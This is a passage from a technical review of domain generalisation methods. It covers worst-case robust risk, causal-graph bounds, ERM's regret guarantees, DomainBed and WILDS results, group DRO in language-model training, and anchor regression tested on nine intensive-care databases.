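The coefficient ½ is ideal if X₂ is a cause and poor if X₂ is only confounded. Ignoring X₂ is poor in the first case and ideal in the second. If these are the only two possibilities, ¼ minimises the worst-case error for every shift above about 1.4, although it is not the best coefficient in either case.

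Different training data could distinguish the confounded version from the causal one. If one more hospital had the same average X₂ but a variance higher by 2, the regression coefficient on X₂ there would be ¼ in the confounded version and ½ in the causal version. Anchor regression would not use this difference, but DRIG would. Shen and colleagues showed that DRIG also protects against shifts in directions where only the variance changed. DRIG cannot help if neither the mean nor the variance of X₂ ever changed.

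### The worst-case robust risk

Kostin and colleagues solve this problem for any number of inputs. In their model, the inputs are X = A + η and the outcome is Y = Xβ + ξ. The shift A acts only on the inputs. The noise terms η and ξ have the same distribution in every environment but may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounders.

The training data determine β only along directions in which the mean or the variance of the inputs changed. Write β_S for this known part. The second moments of a new shift may be at most

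γM + γ′RRᵀ

where M describes directions seen in training, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that no training environment showed. The number γ′ limits the squared size of the shift in the new directions.

Many values of β are compatible with the training data, and each implies a different highest risk over the permitted shifts. The *worst-case robust risk* is the largest of these. For a predictor b it equals

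γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)² + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM(β_S − b) + R₀(b)

R₀(b) is the risk in an unshifted reference environment. The middle term penalises departures from the causal coefficients in directions seen in training. The first term covers the new directions, where ‖Rᵀb‖ measures how strongly the predictor relies on them and C_ker is the maximum length allowed for the unknown part of β.

C_ker comes from the assumption that β has length at most C. Without such a limit, the unknown part of β could be arbitrarily large, and so could the risk of every predictor.

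The lowest achievable risk levels off as γ grows if γ′ is 0, but if new directions appear, it rises without limit as γ′ grows, because no predictor can bring the first term below γ′C_ker². This increase is linear in γ′, which scales with the square of the size of the new shifts, so doubling their size quadruples the term.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that once γ′ exceeds a threshold, the optimal predictor satisfies Rᵀb = 0. It then does not use the inputs in the new directions, which they call abstaining. For smaller γ′ the predictor partly uses these directions, and as γ′ approaches 0, anchor regression becomes optimal.

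If the unknown coefficient a in the two-input model can lie anywhere between −½ and ½, then C_ker = ½ and the worst share of the risk is (½ + |b₂|)²t² + 1 − 2b₂ + 2b₂².

| Shift of X₂ | Worst share at b₂ = ½ | Best b₂ | Worst share at the best b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 16.50 | 0 | 5.00 |

The best coefficient reaches 0 at a shift of about 1.4. For larger shifts, the worst share grows by t² for anchor regression and by a quarter of t² for the abstaining predictor.

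Abstention is optimal here because the limits on a are symmetric about zero. An analyst who knows that X₂ cannot lower the outcome, so that a lies between 0 and ½, should return to b₂ = ¼. At a shift of 4, this reduces the worst share from 5 to 1.625. A limit on the length of β cannot specify the sign of an effect, so the general formula is more cautious than necessary when the likely sign is known.

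In simulations with 15 inputs, Kostin and colleagues trained on a reference environment and six others, each with its own mean shift. When new shifts followed the training directions, the risk of OLS rose steadily with the size of the shift, while the risk of anchor regression levelled off. When shifts in two new directions were added, every method's risk rose, but much faster for OLS and anchor regression than for the worst-case robust predictor. The simulations used the most harmful β compatible with the training data, so they illustrate the theorem but do not show how often such cases arise.

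### The gene-expression experiment

Kostin and colleagues then tested the methods on gene activity in single cells. Their data contain 10,691 untreated cells, along with cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one gene. Suppressing a gene shifts one input, so we know which directions of shift appeared in training.

They chose 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells and predicted each of them from the three others most strongly correlated with it.

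1. Train on the untreated cells plus 20 cells in which one of the three inputs was suppressed.
2. Test on new cells, of which 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% come from experiments that suppressed one of the other two inputs.
3. Vary the strength of the shift by keeping only the test cells closest to the untreated average of the suppressed gene, from the nearest 10% to the nearest 90%.
4. Repeat with each of the three inputs as the one suppressed in training.

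The comparison included OLS, anchor regression and DRIG with γ = 50, the worst-case robust predictor, and invariant causal prediction, which searches for inputs whose relation to the outcome passes a statistical test of stability.

Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the test data had no unseen directions, but did worse than OLS when there was any share of them. In those cases, the worst-case robust predictor had the lowest error, and its lead grew with the share of unseen directions. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose considerably.

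It may seem odd that anchor regression can do worse than OLS here, since both gave X₂ the same coefficient in the two-input model. The inputs were independent in that model, whereas related genes usually are not. The following model has one confounder that affects both inputs:

X₁ = A + H + ε₁
X₂ = H + ε₂
Y = X₁ + 2H + εY

All noise terms have variance 1, and X₂ has no effect on Y. OLS gives the coefficients (1.40, 0.80), and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives (1.15, 0.92). The penalty discourages using X₁ as a proxy for H, because X₁ shifted in training. Anchor regression therefore relies more on X₂, the proxy that happened not to shift. The table also includes a predictor that applies anchor regression with γ = 5 to X₁ alone.

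| New shift | OLS | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | X₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.73 | 4.02 |
| 4 in X₁ | 5.00 | 3.11 | 5.33 |
| 4 in X₂ | 12.68 | 16.36 | 4.02 |

The ranking reverses, as it did in the experiment. Ignoring X₂ greatly increases the error if only X₁ shifts again, and reduces it only if X₂ shifts too.

The experiment supports the theory's main prediction on real data, but its settings limit what readers can conclude about the size of the differences. Only 20 of the 10,711 training cells came from the shifted environment. If the environments are weighted by cell count, as in ordinary anchor regression, γ = 50 covers only about 31% of the shift seen in training. Kostin and colleagues also used one value, C_ker = 1, for all 28 genes, and the data cannot confirm that it is right. They suggest also using the calculation to identify the unseen shift that would do the most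 harm, and collecting data on it next.

### Bounds from a causal graph

An analyst can state which causal mechanisms may change instead of limiting the length of β. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops this approach using a *selection diagram*, which the analyst supplies. This is a causal graph that also marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between each training environment and the new one. An unmarked variable has the same mechanism in both.

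The new environment's distribution usually remains partly unknown even with this information. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore compute the highest risk a given predictor can have in any new environment compatible with the diagram and the training data.

The calculation can be exact for discrete variables. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, X may cause Y, and a hidden variable may influence both. However complicated the hidden variable is, it can only affect the value of X and which of four rules turns X into Y: always 0, always 1, equal to X, or opposite to X. Eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value and a rule, therefore describe every possible model. The training data and the diagram impose linear conditions on these probabilities, and the highest risk under those conditions is a tight upper bound.

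The number of rules grows quickly with the number of variables, so for larger problems Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks. Networks for an unmarked mechanism share their parameters across environments. The algorithm then adjusts the remaining parameters to raise the predictor's risk while still fitting the training data.

The algorithm repeatedly searches for the compatible environment where the current predictor does worst, adds simulated data from it to a collection, and runs group DRO on the whole collection. It stops when a search finds no environment with a much higher risk. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case risk that the diagram allows.

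In one example, the outcome has ten binary causes and shares a hidden cause with a variable W. Another variable, Z, copies the outcome 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms of the ten causes and of W may change. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers.

| Classifier uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | One new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
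| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier's error reaches 90% in the worst compatible environment. The search for the best predictor selects Z alone, with a worst-case error of about 5%. Z is an effect of the outcome, so a rule that allows only causes as predictors would exclude it. Z is safe to use here under the diagram's assumption that its mechanism does not change, which the analyst has to justify from outside knowledge.

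Jalaldoust and colleagues also applied the method to the coloured digits, allowing the link between label and colour to change in any way. The worst-case error was about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for IRM, compared with 0.25 for a classifier trained on greyscale images. Their own method also reached about 0.25, but they note that the comparison is uneven because only their method receives the diagram.

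The figure for IRM is much worse than its error of 0.33 in the original experiment, where 90% of the colours were reversed. Jalaldoust and colleagues attribute such gaps to their search for the worst environment. That explanation fits ERM. Its error depends linearly on the share of reversed colours and would reach 0.92 in the original experiment if all of them were reversed. The same calculation gives only 0.34 for IRM, so their IRM network probably relied more on colour than the original one did.

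In the two-input model, a causal graph would settle the ambiguity if the analyst could rule out a direct effect of X₂ on Y. Only the confounded version would then remain, and the best coefficient for a shift of 4 would be 1/18, with a share of 0.94. If the analyst could instead rule out confounding, the best coefficient would be ½, with a share of 0.5.

Kostin and colleagues assume linear equations and limits on the shifts and the coefficients, but they do not need a graph. Jalaldoust and colleagues allow nonlinear relationships but require a correct graph without loops, discrete variables, and a positive probability for every combination of values. They place no limit on how far a marked mechanism can change, so their bound can be pessimistic when only small changes are likely. The bound can also be too low in practice, because a neural network search may miss the worst environment.

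### When ERM is minimax optimal

All of these results concern a predictor that must face its worst environment once. ERM looks better under other criteria. If environments are random draws from one population, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) bounds the gap in average risk between ERM and the best predictor in its class. With n environments and m cases in each, the gap shrinks at a rate of

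1/√(mn) + 1/√n

The second term does not depend on m, the number of patients per hospital, so more patients per hospital cannot make up for too few hospitals. The full bound includes the term 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of hospitals, and holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a probability of 90%, this term alone is 0.61 with 20 hospitals, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 740. To beat ERM, a method must either converge faster or use models that can extrapolate to new environments. Anchor regression does the latter by assuming linear equations.

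*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) studies a sequence of new environments instead of a single one. It models the problem as a game in which each round has three steps.

1. The learner chooses a predictor.
2. An adversary chooses a mixture of the given environments.
3. The learner incurs the predictor's risk on that mixture and observes the mixture before the next round.

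After T rounds, the learner's regret is its total risk minus the total risk of the best single predictor for the whole sequence. In minimax regret optimisation, regret instead compares a predictor with the best one for each environment separately.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that for strongly convex losses, whose curvature stays above a positive minimum, an adversary can force any learner's regret to grow at least in proportion to log T. ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate, so it is minimax optimal up to a constant factor. Knowing in advance which environments the adversary can mix does not allow a better rate.

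Suppose the outcome is always 0 in hospital A and always 1 in hospital B, and a predictor is a single number used for both. Group DRO gives 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 in each hospital. If B appears in 90 of 100 rounds, the best single number is 0.9, with an average error of 0.09. Group DRO's regret is then 100 × (0.25 − 0.09) = 16, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. ERM's prediction approaches 0.9 with more data, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

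Rosenfeld and colleagues also let the adversary use the bounded negative weights of risk extrapolation. This makes the game much harder because the difference between two convex losses need not be convex. If the adversary can respond to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret per round approaches zero. If the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, the lowest possible regret is of order √T. After 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, while log T is about 9. A version of ERM with random noise added to its objective reaches the √T rate, but only if it can solve non-convex optimisation problems, which are NP-hard in general.

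These results are compatible with the guarantees of group DRO and anchor regression, because low regret allows a large error in any particular round, provided such errors become rare compared with those of the best fixed predictor. The results also require the learner to see outcomes from each new environment and retrain before the next. A company that updates its model after every hospital it adds roughly meets this condition. A hospital that installs a fixed model and needs it to work from the first day faces the single-round problem, where ERM has no such guarantee.

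## Results on held-out image and text domains

Nobody can tell in advance which kinds of shift separate two collections of photographs or texts, so the guarantees alone do not show which method will do best. Much of the early evidence comes from DomainBed and WILDS, two benchmarks released in 2020. Their original scores are out of date because they come from networks much smaller than current ones, but later studies still use the same datasets and rules.

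### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ERM with thirteen other methods on seven image datasets. Two are synthetic, one containing the coloured digits from the original IRM experiment and the other containing digits rotated by up to 75 degrees. In the other five, the environments are photo collections (VLCS), camera-trap sites (Terra Incognita) or styles such as photographs, drawings and clip art (PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet). On these five, every method started from a ResNet-50 network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

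Their software, DomainBed, tests each method in five steps.

1. Keep one environment out of training.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and penalty strength, and train a network with each on 80% of the data from the other environments.
3. Pick one of the 20 networks by a selection rule.
4. Measure its accuracy in the held-out environment.
5. Repeat with each environment held out in turn, and average the accuracies.

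Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times and trained 58,000 networks. Because of step 5, their main scores are averages over held-out environments, so they don't show how a method did in the worst one.

They compared three selection rules:

- *Training-environment validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on the unused 20% of the data from the training environments. It assumes that the new environment resembles them.
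- *Leave-one-environment-out validation* trains extra networks, each without one of the training environments, and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy in the omitted environments. It assumes that old and new environments come from one population.
- *Oracle selection* uses data from the held-out environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report it for comparison but do not consider it a valid way to test a method.

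The table gives average accuracy in per cent, on the coloured digits alone and over all seven datasets.

| Method | Training validation: digits | All seven | Leave-one-out: digits | All seven | Oracle: digits | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 66.6 | 36.7 | 63.2 | 57.8 | 68.7 |
| Group DRO | 52.1 | 64.8 | 36.8 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 67.9 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 65.4 | 40.3 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
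| V-REx | 51.8 | 65.6 | 36.9 | 60.6 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 67.5 | 39.7 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 69.2 |

ERM has a higher overall average than group DRO, IRM and V-REx under every rule. Of the other methods in the table, only CORAL, the feature-matching penalty, does better than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point, but in their table CORAL leads by 1.8 points under the leave-one-out rule. That lead may be due to chance, since they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, and the first version of the paper (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported a lead of only 0.1 points. IRM's position was just as unstable, moving from 0.3 points ahead of ERM under oracle selection in the first version to 1.8 points behind in the second.

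Much of the robust methods' deficit relative to ERM comes from DomainNet. With training validation, group DRO, IRM and V-REx reached 33 to 34% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 41% for ERM. On the other six datasets, V-REx and ERM both averaged about 71%.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the five non-digit datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that most of the other methods can behave like ERM, because their penalty strength can go to zero. A score close to ERM's may therefore mean only that a weak penalty was selected.

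### How the selection rule changes the ranking

The rule matters for the coloured digits because colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments, while shape agrees with it 75% of the time.

When the third environment, where the colours are reversed, is held out, a network that uses colour is right 85% of the time on validation data from the other two, and one that uses shape is right 75% of the time. Training validation therefore selects the network that uses colour, which is right only 10% of the time in the held-out environment. If either of the other environments is held out, the training data include the reversed one. Colour then agrees with the label about half the time, so the network learns shape and reaches up to 75%. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is 53%, close to the scores of about 52% in the table, so an average near chance here combines two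 good results with one far below chance.

The leave-one-out rule does worse still, because it can favour a network that has learned nothing. When the 90% environment is held out, the rule trains one network on the 80% environment and tests it on the reversed one, then trains another with the two environments swapped. Networks that use colour score 10% and 20% in these tests, while guessing scores 50% in both. If the rule selects settings that lead to guessing whenever the 80% or 90% environment is held out, the average is (50 + 50 + 10)/3 = 36.7%, which is ERM's score in the table.

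Under oracle selection, IRM and V-REx lead ERM by 9 to 10 points on the coloured digits. If IRM's accuracy in the first two environments is at most 75%, its average of 67.7% implies at least 53% in the reversed one. The penalty can therefore greatly reduce the model's reliance on colour, but an analyst could not find the settings that achieve this with either of the selection rules usable in practice.

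Choosing settings by validation on the training environments disadvantages any method that gives up accuracy there to gain stability, because this validation measures the lost accuracy but not the added stability. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to the coloured digits. When colour agrees with the label 70% of the time in the added environment, accuracy in the worst environment remains far below the median. When colour agrees 20% of the time, accuracy becomes similar across environments.

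With the reversed environment held out, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the training cases after the first addition (the average of 90, 80 and 70), so it is still a better guide than shape. After the second addition, colour agrees in only 63% of cases, and even ERM does better to use shape. Both additions supply the same number of environments, so the difference comes from the content of the new environment.

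### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their own datasets were realistic, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a few cartoons. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, including two of text and one of computer code.

| What changes in the test data | Datasets and their environments | Usual measure |
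|---|---|---|
| The environments are new | iWildCam (323 camera traps), Camelyon17 (tissue slides from 5 hospitals), RxRx1 (cell images from 51 laboratory batches), OGB-MolPCBA (120,084 molecular scaffolds), GlobalWheat (47 combinations of place and time) | Average error |
| The proportions of groups seen in training | CivilComments (online comments that mention 16 demographic groups) | Error in the worst group |
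| Both | FMoW (satellite images from 16 years and 5 regions), PovertyMap (23 countries, urban and rural), Amazon (reviews by 2,586 users), Py150 (code from 8,421 repositories) | Depends on the dataset |

The distinction in the last column affects how to read any WILDS score. For datasets with new environments, the standard score is an average, as in DomainBed. Worst-case scores mostly cover groups that were present in training.

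FMoW combines new environments with known groups. The test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions, and the measure is accuracy in the worst region. Koh and colleagues describe a model that identifies land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% from Africa. A method that raises the figure for Africa has improved on a known region in new years, but this doesn't show that it would do well in a region it has never seen.

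Koh and colleagues found that, on all ten datasets, ERM did substantially worse on the shifted test data than on data like its training data. Existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap. Group DRO suits CivilComments, where its guarantee applies, but simple reweighting did at least as well on such comments in a later comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

For the ten WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues chose only shifts that substantially reduce performance. They also describe several real shifts that do not, such as Yelp reviews by new users and driving scenes from new locations. WILDS therefore measures how well methods reduce a known drop in performance, but it cannot be used to estimate how often new environments cause one.

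### Newer comparisons and pretrained models

Jiang and colleagues retested several methods in 2026 on FMoW and iWildCam, with five runs each. They compared ERM, IRM, quantile risk minimisation, ARM-CML (which adjusts its predictions to a batch of unlabelled test images) and their own method, which weights classifiers by style. All figures are percentage accuracies.

| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, average over images | iWildCam, average over sites |
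|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 33.3 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 29.1 | 34.6 | 23.4 |
| Quantile risk minimisation | 46.9 | 28.9 | 40.8 | 32.2 |
| ARM-CML | 47.9 | 29.5 | 54.1 | 49.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.7 | 50.0 |

IRM does not beat ERM in any column. The worst-region differences are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which is up to about 2 points. On iWildCam, IRM's accuracy varied by 10 points between runs. Every method's accuracy at the worst camera site was close to the lower limit, so we cannot use it to compare them.

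The FMoW comparison is not entirely fair to the invariance penalties. The training environments were years, so the IRM penalty applied to differences between years, while the worst-case measure compares regions. There is no direct reason to expect such a penalty to improve performance in Africa.

The two methods with the highest averages on both datasets had an advantage because they use unlabelled images from the new environment. But matching the style of that environment explains little of the gain on FMoW. When Jiang and colleagues gave all their classifiers equal weight, average accuracy was 49.7%, only half a point lower. The matching clearly mattered on iWildCam, where the same change lowered the average by 17 points.

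These experiments again used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a small model by current standards. With larger pretrained models, it becomes unclear whether a test environment is new. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the usual definition of the task ignores what a network learned in pretraining. The definition also concerns a single test environment, so it gives no reason to report the worst result across several.

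The first objection has more force for models trained on images from the whole web. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that researchers once built test sets from styles that ImageNet lacked, whereas web-scale collections cover so many styles that they may already contain the test environment. A large model that classifies sketches well after fine-tuning on photographs may have seen many sketches before, in which case its score is little evidence about the fine-tuning method.

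In none of these comparisons did an invariance method consistently beat ERM. The comparisons also do not establish what IRM or V-REx would add to a large pretrained model, because that would require a test environment known to be absent from the pretraining data.

### Whether the benchmarks can show a benefit

ERM's good results may partly reflect the choice of test data. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the test environments, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, 2025) argues that this pattern and ERM's lead are both artefacts of test data that lack the kind of shift that makes an unstable feature harmful.

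The coloured digits can illustrate the argument. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training data and in a share q of the test data. A network bases a share s of its predictions on colour and the rest on shape, which is right 75% of the time. Then

training accuracy = 0.75 + 0.10s
test accuracy = 0.75 + (q − 0.75)s

| Predictions based on colour | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, q = 0.80 | Test accuracy, q = 0.10 |
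|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 10% |

At q = 0.80, colour is less reliable than in training, but a network still gains by using it. Methods with higher training accuracy also have higher test accuracy, and a method that ignores colour has the lowest. Such a method can have the highest test accuracy only if q falls below 0.75. At q = 0.10 the ranking is reversed, and methods with higher training accuracy have lower test accuracy.

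In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen states that a benchmark can reveal whether a model relies on causes if the other associations with the outcome reverse in the test data or become weak enough relative to the noise. When they reverse, training and test accuracy do not have a strong positive correlation across models, so anyone with a collection of trained models can check for a reversal.

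The argument explains why a comparison on the wrong data can't favour invariance, but invariance methods may still fail on the right data. The coloured digits satisfy the condition when the reversed environment is held out, yet IRM and V-REx scored about the same as ERM with training validation. In the worst-case test of Jalaldoust and colleagues, IRM did worse than random guessing. Choosing the penalty strength remains difficult even if the benchmark is well designed.

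A less favourable explanation of accuracy on the line is that reversals may be rare in reality. If so, a benchmark without them is realistic, and an analyst should expect ERM to do well. WILDS somewhat supports this explanation, because Koh and colleagues chose its tasks with specialists in each field. They also warn that robustness to artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits, may not carry over to real ones.

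Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a pooled test set can hide reversals of accuracy on the line, the positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test data for subsets in which this correlation does not hold. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and the images or texts in them had something recognisable in common.

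The digits show how this can happen. Suppose 90% of the test cases come from an environment where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, and 10% come from the reversed environment. Overall, colour is right in 77.5% of cases and shape in 75%, so a benchmark that reports only the average would rank the network that uses colour first. In the reversed environment, that network is right only 10% of the time.

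OODSelect searches for subsets where a pattern fails, and such a search will tend to find some by chance. Shared features among a subset's members are therefore important evidence that the failure is real. These subsets also reveal a weakness of ordinary models, but they do not show that an invariance penalty would fix it.

Salaudeen is concerned about high-stakes uses. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, he objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate predictions in deployment. A benchmark without a reversal provides no reassurance to someone who has to guard against a rare one, however realistic the benchmark's averages are.

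### Group DRO in language-model training

Group DRO is also used for language models, where the groups are usually sources of text, kinds of task or groups of people. Xie and colleagues (2023) used it in *DoReMi* to decide how much text to take from each source, such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. They trained a 280-million-parameter model with group DRO, then used its group weights to mix the training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. The loss for each source was the excess over a reference model's loss, so the objective resembles minimax regret more than ordinary group DRO.

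The larger model's average accuracy on a set of language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher with the new mixture than with the default one. Xie and colleagues did not use those tasks to set the weights. But the result is an average, and they measured the model's loss only on sources that had appeared in training.

Ramesh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to preference training, which adjusts a language model to people's judgements of its answers. Their method, group robust preference optimisation, gives more weight to the groups of people whose preferences the model fits worst. On survey data from several countries, it improved results for the worst-performing group, but the groups were again ones seen in training.

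The newest application is distillation, in which a model learns from other models. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter student with a teacher each for mathematics, programming and following instructions. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher for that kind of prompt scores each word of the answer. Group DRO gives more weight to the kind of task on which the student differs most from its teacher.

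In this setting, the weights of ordinary group DRO largely followed noise. The task with the highest estimated loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. In 54% of the steps without a sudden spike, the gap between the highest and second-highest loss was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. When the loss on programming briefly rose to about 30 times its usual level, the weight on programming rose from 0.30 to 0.56. It stayed high until the end of training, even though programming was no longer the worst task, because each weight depends on the total of all past losses, including the spike.

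Chen and colleagues therefore changed three parts of the procedure. Differences within the range of the noise now have little effect on the weights, and the algorithm clips extreme losses before using them. It also compares each task's current loss with the lowest the student has reached on that task, so extra weight goes to tasks on which the student is getting worse and no longer to tasks that are merely hard.

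The table shows average accuracy in per cent over three runs. Open-MOPD is an earlier method that balances the three kinds of task without group DRO. AIME25 contains mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench v6 contains programming problems, and the last two benchmarks test instruction following.

| Method | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench v6 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 23.3 | 21.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 |
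| Open-MOPD | 24.7 | 22.3 | 74.3 | 23.7 |
| Ordinary group DRO | 24.7 | 22.1 | 74.0 | 23.4 |
| Revised group DRO | 26.1 | 23.0 | 74.7 | 23.1 |

The revised method leads on the first three benchmarks, but most of its advantage does not depend on the robust objective. In a single run without the step that raises the weight of worsening tasks, accuracy fell by 0.2 points on AIME25 and rose by 1 point on IFEval. Turning off the noise adjustment or the limit on extreme losses reduced AIME25 accuracy more. Chen and colleagues chose the version of each model with the best average score across the tasks, which resembles the oracle rule in DomainBed.

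Only IFBench tests something deliberately absent from the training prompts, namely 58 new kinds of instruction. Both versions of group DRO scored slightly lower on it than Open-MOPD, by at most 0.6 points. These scores are averages over all the prompts, so they do not show how any method did on the hardest new kind of instruction.

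## Results on held-out hospitals and other tabular data

The image and text comparisons did not include anchor regression, whose theory assumes a linear model of measured inputs. It is better suited to tables of measurements, such as hospital records. The largest test so far is the intensive-care study by Londschien and colleagues, which covers nine databases, about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations.

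### Nine intensive-care databases

The researchers treated six databases as a core group. They set the other three apart before testing because these differ most in their patients and recorded variables. One contains only children, another only patients with a suspected infection, and the third has sparser records. The last two columns of the table give the share of prediction times that were followed by the event.

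| Database | Country | Stays | Circulatory failure within 8 hours | Acute kidney injury within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | Netherlands | 22,897 | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| eICU | USA | 188,257 | 17.8% | 10.2% |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| MIMIC-III (2001–2008) | USA | 34,154 | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | USA | 93,679 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| SICdb | Austria | 27,115 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
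| NWICU (set apart, sparse records) | USA | 28,150 | 15.1% | 4.3% |
| PICdb (set apart, children) | China | 13,516 | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Zigong (set apart, infections) | China | 2,583 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Two of the four tasks were to predict these events. The other two were to predict the logarithm of blood lactate four hours ahead and of blood creatinine 24 hours ahead. Lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen, and creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The creatinine outcome itself has a large mean shift, from a mean log of 0.23 in eICU to −0.38 in the children's database, so a typical value is about 46% lower in the children.

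Some of the differences come from the labels. The children's database and Zigong contain few blood pressure readings, so Londschien and colleagues had to change the definition of a patient without circulatory failure for those two datasets. No training method can correct for a label that is defined slightly differently in the new hospital.

They tested linear anchor regression and its decision-tree version, anchor boosting, on 100 to 200 inputs that summarise each patient's recent history. The anchor was the database label. To test on a core database, they trained on the other five, and to test on a database set apart, they trained on all six core databases. The baseline was the same model with gamma = 1, which is ordinary training.

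### The size of the gains

Anchor boosting with gamma above 1 lowered the squared error for creatinine by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% on the children's database. Linear anchor regression lowered it by 1 to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and the children's database, and by less on eICU and MIMIC-III.

Kidney injury predictions were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a model can catch most true events with few false alarms. Anchor boosting improved this area by about 1% on some databases and about 4% on the children's database. For lactate and circulatory failure, it also helped on only some of the databases, often those that differed from the rest.

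These figures show what a well-chosen gamma can achieve. An analyst would have to choose gamma without seeing the new hospital's outcomes, so the figures are closer to DomainBed's oracle scores than to what one should expect in practice. The study shows that the anchor penalty can improve on ordinary training, but it does not compare the penalty with other robust methods such as group DRO, IRM or V-REx.

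Even so, Londschien and colleagues describe their result as a rare success. They cite a 2024 study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, which found that many other domain generalisation methods offered little benefit over simple baselines in intensive care. They also cite a 2022 study of changes over time in clinical data as evidence that such methods often fail to beat simple baselines.

The penalty weights each database by its number of observations, which may have limited the gains. With all six core databases in the training data for circulatory failure, SICdb has 38% of the weight but only 7% of the stays. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise equal weights when environments differ this much in size.

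### Converting errors into local patients

A 1% reduction in squared error is hard to interpret, and errors are not directly comparable across hospitals because outcomes are harder to predict at some of them. Londschien and colleagues therefore asked how many patients from the new hospital one would need to train an equally good model from scratch, and answered this in four steps.

1. Draw 25, 35, 50 or more patients at random from the new hospital's training data, and fit a model to these patients alone.
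2. Repeat with 20 random draws of each size and take the median error.
3. Find the smallest number of patients at which this median matches the error of the model trained elsewhere.
4. Compare that number for gamma = 1 and for larger values of gamma.

In the best cases, the anchor penalty roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the models trained elsewhere. This happened with anchor boosting on MIMIC-III, and with linear anchor regression on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. For the children's database, fewer than 100 local patients were enough, and the penalty raised the number by relatively little.

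The largest percentage gain is equivalent to adding few local patients because error falls quickly with the first patients and slowly after that. For example, suppose a model trained on n local patients has a squared error of 0.2 + 0.4/√n. With 3,600 patients, its error is 0.2067, and lowering that by 1% takes about 7,560 patients in total, roughly twice as many. With 64 patients, its error is 0.25, and lowering that by 3% takes only 89 in total.

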